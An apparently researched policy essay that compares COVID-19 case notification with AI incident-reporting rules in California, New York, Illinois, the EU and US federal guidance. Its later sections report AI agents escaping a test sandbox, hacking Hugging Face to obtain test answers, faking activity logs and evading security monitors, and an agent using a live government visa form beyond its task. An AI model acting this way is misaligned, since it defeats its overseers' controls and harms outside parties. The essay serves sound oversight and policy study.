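# What COVID-19 case reporting teaches about mandatory AI reporting rules

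## How disease notification works, and what AI reporting shares with it

In disease notification, clinicians and laboratories report cases of certain diseases to a public health authority. The law usually requires them to do this, and the diseases that must be reported are called notifiable diseases. Health officials use the reports to spot outbreaks, make sure patients get treatment, and track whether a disease is spreading or dying out. Governments have recently begun to impose similar duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence. Depending on where they operate, some developers must now report dangerous incidents, the amount of computation used to train their largest models, or what those models can do.

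COVID-19 strained disease notification systems more than anything had in decades, and left a detailed record of how they performed. What does that record imply for rules that require AI developers to report?

The COVID-19 case counts reported in the news in 2020 were less reliable than they looked. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* (Miller, Charepoo and colleagues, 2022) compared American case and death counts from five organisations, including Johns Hopkins University and the New York Times, between March and June of that year. These compilers generally took their figures from state and county health departments, so in principle they were copying the same numbers. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which equals 1 when two sources match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. At state level it averaged 0.86 for new cases and 0.66 for deaths, even after the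 researchers smoothed the daily figures to help the sources line up. Over one nine-day stretch, two compilers reached the same total of 294 new cases with very different daily counts, and one of them had 167 cases on a single day and minus 59 on another. A negative count appears when someone revises a running total downwards. The researchers' own volunteer-run dataset had the lowest agreement, so some of the discrepancies came from the compilers rather than the health departments. Telling the two apart requires knowing the steps between an infection and a published count.

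### The reporting chain

When a person falls ill with salmonellosis, a bacterial infection that usually comes from food, the infection is the event. The next step is detection, which happens only if she sees a doctor and the doctor orders a test. Someone then compares the result with a case definition, the written criteria for deciding whether an event counts and must be reported. If it does, a report goes to the health department. An official there interprets it, for example by checking whether it is a lone case or the fourth that week from the same restaurant, and decides whether to act. From time to time, the people who run the system revise the list of diseases and the definitions.

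Statisticians call the sequence from real events to recorded numbers the data-generating process. Each step can change the recorded number even when the amount of disease stays the same. *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives salmonellosis as an example of a mild illness that often goes unreported, because many patients never seek care and clinicians are less likely to report the cases they do diagnose. Plague and rabies are probably reported much more completely. Ascertainment is the share of real events that a system detects and records. If 1,000 people catch an infection and the health department learns of 100, ascertainment is 10%. If it learns of 150 the following month, there may be more infections, or there may just be more testing. A new diagnostic test or a reworded case definition can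 also change the count without any change in infections.

Most notification is passive surveillance, in which the authority waits for reports to come in. In active surveillance, the authority collects the data itself, for instance by testing a random sample of the population, whether or not they feel ill. Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues (2024), in *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States*, write that only the United Kingdom and Luxembourg did such sampling on a large scale during the pandemic, perhaps because of the cost and logistics. Passive reporting is easier to run across a whole country, but its results depend on who can get a test and who has a reason to avoid one.

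Lipsitch and colleagues also separate two goals of "surveillance" that people often conflate: early warning that something new has appeared, and support for decisions during an epidemic, such as when to scale a response up or down. A single report can be enough for a warning, but decisions need totals that are roughly comparable from week to week. A system sensitive enough to catch everything early will also raise false alarms. Each alarm takes money and attention to answer, so the researchers think that in most situations a high proportion of alarms must be genuine.

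### Notification in the United States

An American doctor's duty to report cases of disease comes from state and local law. In ordinary times, no federal rule requires doctors to report cases to the national government. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* divides the process into two stages. In case reporting, hospitals, clinicians and laboratories must send information about a diagnosed patient to the health department. In case notification, the health department voluntarily passes data on to the CDC.

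A local department can use a case report to make sure that the patient receives treatment and to offer testing to people who were in contact with her. The CDC receives records without identifying details and uses them to recognise outbreaks, watch for changes in the pattern of disease and decide which control programmes to fund. Much of the reporting is now automatic. Laboratories send results electronically, and some hospital record systems send case reports without anyone typing them in. CDC software checks the incoming notifications and lets each department see the quality problems in its own data.

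Reports reach the CDC from 57 jurisdictions: the 50 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and five territories. More than 3,000 state, local, tribal and territorial agencies together send nearly 3 million case reports a year on about 120 diseases and conditions, according to *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE). CSTE, the professional association of the people who do this work in health departments, designates which diseases are nationally notifiable. Members of CSTE and the CDC propose a new disease or data element in a position statement, and the participating state and local health departments vote on it at CSTE's annual meeting, according to a federal filing, *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*.

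*Candida auris*, a yeast that causes serious infections in hospitals, was added to the list in 2019, and COVID-19 was added in April 2020. Health departments were already counting COVID-19 cases by then, since the compilers Miller and colleagues studied were collecting county figures in March.

States are not required to report a disease just because it is on the national list. American agencies call a disease "reportable" if state law requires reporting it and "nationally notifiable" if it is on the shared list. Coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection, is nationally notifiable, but some states do not require their clinicians to report it and so send the CDC no data on it. The national definitions also classify cases as confirmed, probable or suspect, and the CDC notes that jurisdictions can differ in how their reporting policies treat these classes.

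Leaving so much to the states makes some sense, because they hold most of the power to respond. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that state, territorial, local and tribal governments make nearly all the binding decisions in American public health, from quarantine orders to limits on gatherings, and that they typically do not coordinate with one another.

### Notification between countries

The international rules are in the International Health Regulations (2005), an agreement under which countries warn the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, of outbreaks that might cross borders. The full text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Each country names a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the country's notifications.

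What a country must notify depends on a decision chart in Annex 2. Four diseases go straight to the WHO, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several others do not trigger a notification automatically, but officials must always put them through four questions. The same goes for any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows yet. The questions are:

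1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country must notify if the answer to any two of the four questions is "yes". Suppose that a dozen people in one city develop severe pneumonia and tests for every known cause come back negative. Officials may not know how deadly the illness is, but they can still say that it is unexpected and, if some of the patients have recently travelled, that it could spread abroad. Under the guidance attached to the chart, an event can also count as serious with very few human cases or none, provided that it poses a significant risk. The fourth question differs from the others because it is about what other governments might do to the country that reports.

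The Regulations require a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Annex 1 gives national authorities up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A country can therefore comply and still take three days after the report reaches national authorities, plus any time the report took to reach them from a local clinic. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials count the 24 hours from confirmation of the case if the disease is on the automatic list, and they seek sign-off from the health ministry before they notify. When they strongly suspect a case but cannot confirm it, they may talk to the WHO without waiting.

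After notifying the WHO of an event, a country must keep sending it case definitions, laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths as it learns them. If the WHO picks up a report from an unofficial source, it asks the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. The WHO generally does not share notified information widely with other countries until certain conditions are met, for instance until it has confirmed international spread. Its Director-General takes advice from an emergency committee and then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal label for the most serious events.

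The WHO's members amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and explicitly listed clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause in the decision chart. They also changed "may" to "should" in the provision on keeping the WHO advised when a country lacks the information to complete the chart. The 24-hour limit and the two-out-of-four test did not change. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for most countries. The date is a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier round of changes. Countries can opt out, and Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation, counts 11 rejections and 2 reservations.

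The United States is among the countries that rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations, doing so on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) asserted that the new text would let the WHO order global lockdowns. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". On 22 January 2026, the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from the WHO. The administration also says that the Regulations no longer bind the country at all, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF.

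The WHO's members do not accept that the United States has left. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues, which it has not done. In May 2026 a committee of the members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million is still unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* quotes a former WHO legal counsel, Gian Luca Burci, who takes the decision to mean that the WHO still considers the country a member. If so, the Regulations as they stood before 2024 presumably still oblige it to notify the WHO. In practice, the administration has been looking into bilateral agreements to get news of outbreaks and has considered building its own detection system.

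### The same chain with an AI developer in it

AI rules ask for reports on three kinds of thing, and the chain fits some of them better than others.

Incident reporting is the part of AI reporting that most closely resembles disease notification. An AI system does something harmful or helps a person do it, and someone has to notice, compare the event with a legal definition and send a report to an authority that can act on it. The reportable event is a "critical safety incident" in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. To detect incidents, these companies need some way to monitor what their systems do in use. Monitoring is harder with agents, which are AI systems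 that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line, because no person looks at each step as it happens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws set a threshold for this measure of size to define which companies are frontier developers. A company doesn't need to detect a large training run the way a doctor detects an infection, because it planned and paid for the run. The difficulty is in defining which operations count towards the total.

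For capabilities, the difficulty is again detection. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biology. Until someone runs a suitable test, a model may have an ability its developer does not know about, much as a person can carry an infection without symptoms. A report on capabilities therefore depends on the choice of test as well as the model.

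A developer reports on its own product, so its position is closer to that of a government notifying the WHO of an outbreak on its own territory than to that of a doctor reporting on a patient. Most of the surveillance that AI rules have set up so far is passive, meaning that the authority waits for reports to come in. Even if a developer runs hundreds of evaluations before releasing a model, surveillance is still passive when the authority only reads the results in the developer's filing. It becomes active when the authority, or an evaluator working on its behalf, tests the model.

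## What AI developers must report, to whom and by when

In the United States, a company's duty to report an AI incident comes from state law, as a doctor's duty to report a disease does. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report incidents, although federal bodies began pressing for reports in the autumn of 2026. The European Union has a single regulation, the AI Act, with separate reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models and for companies that sell AI products for sensitive uses.

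The table covers incident reports only. Fewer rules deal with training compute and capabilities, and they mostly work through other channels.

| Rule | Start | Who reports | Deadline | Receiver | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, any suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
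| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from learning of the incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general; for 24-hour reports, law enforcement or a public safety authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
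| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 in the 2024 text | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |

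### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the oldest of the three state laws, and the other two borrow heavily from it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does after the original training run. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

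SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to the large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model and then concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The law uses training compute only to decide which developers it covers, and doesn't require them to report the figure to anyone.

The event that a developer must report is a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

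1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

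"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

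If a thief copied a model's weights and used the model to steal $10 million from a bank, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion. SB 53's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly, so that property damage from stolen weights is enough, but that definition only helps to settle which employees the law protects. No escape by an AI agent had clearly met the reporting definition by the end of November 2026, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

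SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. The developer may amend the report as it learns more but doesn't have to, whereas the International Health Regulations require follow-up reports.

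If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, so California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) might not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's guide for people filing reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's reports optional.

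Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't obtain them by request. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

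SB 53 has separate channels for information about what models can do, the first of which covers models used inside the company that built them. A developer may use a new model for its own research and software long before customers can use it, and outsiders would have no way to observe the consequences. Large frontier developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the agency in writing of "another reasonable schedule." They are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them.

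Developers must also report to the public. When a frontier developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

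Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought most of the act's definitions into line with California's but set a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

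In a memo that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quoted in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a company's engineers notice something odd on Monday and its lawyers conclude on Friday that it meets the definition, the 72 hours begin on Friday. The International Health Regulations also start the reporting period after an assessment, but they limit how long the assessment may take. California's 15 days run from discovery, which SB 53 does not define.

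Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can modify the models and run them elsewhere. Disease reporting has no real equivalent to this problem. According to Hochul's memo, if an unaffiliated company has modified a model that is later involved in an incident, the original developer can describe in its report the limits of what it knows.

New York requires incident reports to include the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which will begin publishing annual reports in 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported in December 2025. The attorney general can sue a developer under the act, but a person harmed in an incident can't.

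Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Developers there must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From the start of 2027, they must have a current disclosure statement on file with the same agency. This register, which California lacks, should show the state which large companies to expect reports from.

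Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits could eventually give the state some evidence that doesn't come solely from the developer. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework both begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice, because a frontier developer will almost certainly operate in all three states.

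From January, a developer may have to report one serious incident to four offices in three states, on two different deadlines. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to share AI incident reports with the federal government. Similarly, health departments share case data with the CDC voluntarily.

### The European Union

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task. A system is a product built with AI, and it may contain someone else's model. The distinction determines which reporting duties apply, when they apply and who receives the reports.

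The EU is the only jurisdiction in the table where training compute triggers a report. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will be met. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computers for them in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training has finished. The developer may argue in the notification that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Commission decides whether to accept this argument and must publish a list of the models that do pose systemic risk.

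Developers of the models on that list have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and keep the models secure. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

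- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is wider than the American one. A single death is enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. The definition also has no billion-dollar minimum, so the $10 million bank theft in the earlier example might well qualify as serious harm to property.

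Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set reporting deadlines in days. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories have two days to make an initial report if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They must describe the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the evidence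 that the model was involved, and what they did in response. They should also include patterns from their own monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. California's four-item form requires much less information.

The code also requires signatories to report on the capabilities of each model with systemic risk. A signatory must give the AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market, including the results of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information of this kind from disclosure.

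The duties in Articles 52 and 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, which, according to Fischer and Presta, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident, while Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

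Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or forms part of a medical device. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. "Serious incident" has the same definition as in Article 55.

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or was reasonably likely to have caused, an incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the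 authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Those rules include the test for which systems are high-risk, so delaying them would leave Article 73 with little to apply to until they take effect.

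### The federal position in the United States

For a little over a year, the US government planned to collect reports on both training compute and capabilities. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

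The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and size. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

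In a September 2026 Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella found no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some older laws apply when an AI incident is also another kind of incident, such as a data breach. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it would matter to investors. All 50 US states require companies to notify people whose personal information they have exposed. But if a developer sees a model deceive its testers and no data leaks, it may have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

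The federal reporting system is incomplete even for ordinary cyberattacks. A 2022 federal law will require companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, but only once CISA issues a final rule. That rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

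The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other companies led the government to change its approach in the autumn of 2026, but the statutes stayed the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". They committed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as leaving the companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

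In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the real form on a live government website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had unveiled days earlier, then declared that companies must report any incident with their models at once and act promptly to repair the damage. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

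The word "must" overstates a demand that has no clear legal basis. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. A developer might comply anyway, because the government is an important customer and could regulate it later, but SB 53 at least sets a fine for failing to report.

Three federal agencies published more detailed advice on 16 October: NIST, the government's standards agency; the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence; and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The last three practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer notes that the document sets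 up channels for sending reports to all three agencies.

Unlike the state laws, the practices are unenforceable, but their definition of an incident covers far more. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It can happen during development or testing and need not affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, even though the State Department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised.

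The definition excludes cases in which an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies treat the agent in those cases as having followed instructions, even though they came from an attacker. Their document defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It advises companies to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. The agencies list a common severity scale as future work.

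As of mid-September 2026, Congress had not decided what AI developers must report. Lawmakers had introduced a bill that would make companies report attempts by their systems to evade human oversight, and the Senate was considering another that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Federal guidance could become binding under California law before Congress acts. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting rules if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow such a document and then failed to meet its standards would violate California law, even if the document was voluntary at the federal level.

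## Deciding which events must be reported

AI reporting rules would produce very different numbers of reports from the same events, mostly because they define a reportable incident differently. Case definitions have the same effect in disease reporting. Health departments miss real cases when the definition is too strict, and receive reports about people with other illnesses when it is too loose.

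Suppose 10,000 people in a city have a cough and a fever, and 100 of them have a new virus. If doctors report only patients who have pneumonia and recently traveled to the place where the virus appeared, they might report 50 people, 30 of whom have the virus. This case definition has a sensitivity of 30%, because it finds 30 of the 100 cases, and a positive predictive value of 60%, because 30 of the 50 reports are correct. If doctors instead report everyone with a cough and a high fever, they might find 95 of the cases but also report 4,000 people who have flu or a cold. Sensitivity rises to 95%, but the positive predictive value falls to about 2%.

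A good laboratory test improves both figures. At the start of an outbreak there may be no test, or too few, so officials have to choose which kind of error they prefer. Someone looking for the first cases in a country can tolerate far more false alarms than someone deciding whom to isolate.

### COVID-19's changing definitions

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first covered only patients with a link to Wuhan whose pneumonia had not improved with antibiotics, and doctors could confirm a case only by sequencing the virus's genome. Later versions included patients with milder illness and patients with no known link to Wuhan or to another case.

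The fifth version of China's case definition, from early February, let doctors in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, diagnose a patient from symptoms and a chest scan without a positive laboratory test. When officials first included these patients in the published figures, for 12 February, China's count rose by more than 15,000 in a day. Hubei reported 14,840 of the new cases, and 13,332 of those were "clinically diagnosed" under the new rule. Many of these patients had presumably been ill for days or weeks. Hubei listed the clinically diagnosed cases separately, so readers could subtract them, but anyone who saw only the total would have thought that the epidemic had suddenly accelerated.

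Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve and transmission parameters in mainland China*, modelled how much of the recorded growth came from changes in the case definition. They estimated that the share of infections counted as cases rose about sevenfold between the first version and the second, nearly threefold between the second and the fourth, and another fourfold with the fifth. Each broadening therefore made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did. They also estimated that China would have counted 232,000 cases by 20 February, rather than the official 55,508, if it had used the fifth version from the start and had enough tests. The 95% interval is wide, from 161,000 to 359,000, but even the low end is nearly three times the official count.

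Suthar, Schubert and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 case definitions in the 25 countries with the highest reported case counts and found that 92% departed from the WHO's definition. When one of these countries reported more cases than another, the difference could be partly due to how each defined a case.

The most harmful early definitions were probably the ones that decided who could be tested. In January and most of February 2020, the CDC's criteria generally required a patient with symptoms to have travelled to China or had contact with a known case. On 19 February, UC Davis Medical Center in California received a seriously ill patient who had done neither. The hospital later told its staff that it had asked for a test and that the CDC had not run one immediately because the patient did not fit the criteria. The result came back positive on 26 February, making this the first American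 case with no known source. The CDC widened its criteria the next day. The old criteria were based on the assumption that the virus was not yet spreading inside the United States, and under them doctors had little chance of finding out that it was.

### The Hugging Face break-in under state law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to an isolated test environment. Without being told to, the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

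Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible and that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

This was clearly an incident in the ordinary sense of the word. The automated news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classed it as one in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). It is much harder to show that it was a "critical safety incident", a term that California, New York and Illinois define the same way. Only California's law was in force at the time. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under it.

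Three of the four categories require actual harm. Theft or tampering with a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Loss of control seems a fair description of what happened to OpenAI, but it also counts only if it results in death or injury.

The category for catastrophic risk comes a little closer to covering the break-in. Its list of dangerous conduct includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both. But the harm must come from a risk on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and the break-in did limited financial damage.

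Deception is the only category that does not require harm. A developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have been deceptive, since they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. It was also possible that the agents had used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to see as anything other than an attempt to deceive monitors. METR and its partner Redwood Research also found that the agents evaded automated security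 checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported.

Commentators disagree about whether the law's exclusion for evaluations covers the OpenAI incident. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better.

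They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. Agents that can hack by themselves make a future catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in what models can do, and a break-in that injures no one is far less severe than an event with mass casualties. The law doesn't specify how much extra risk is "material".

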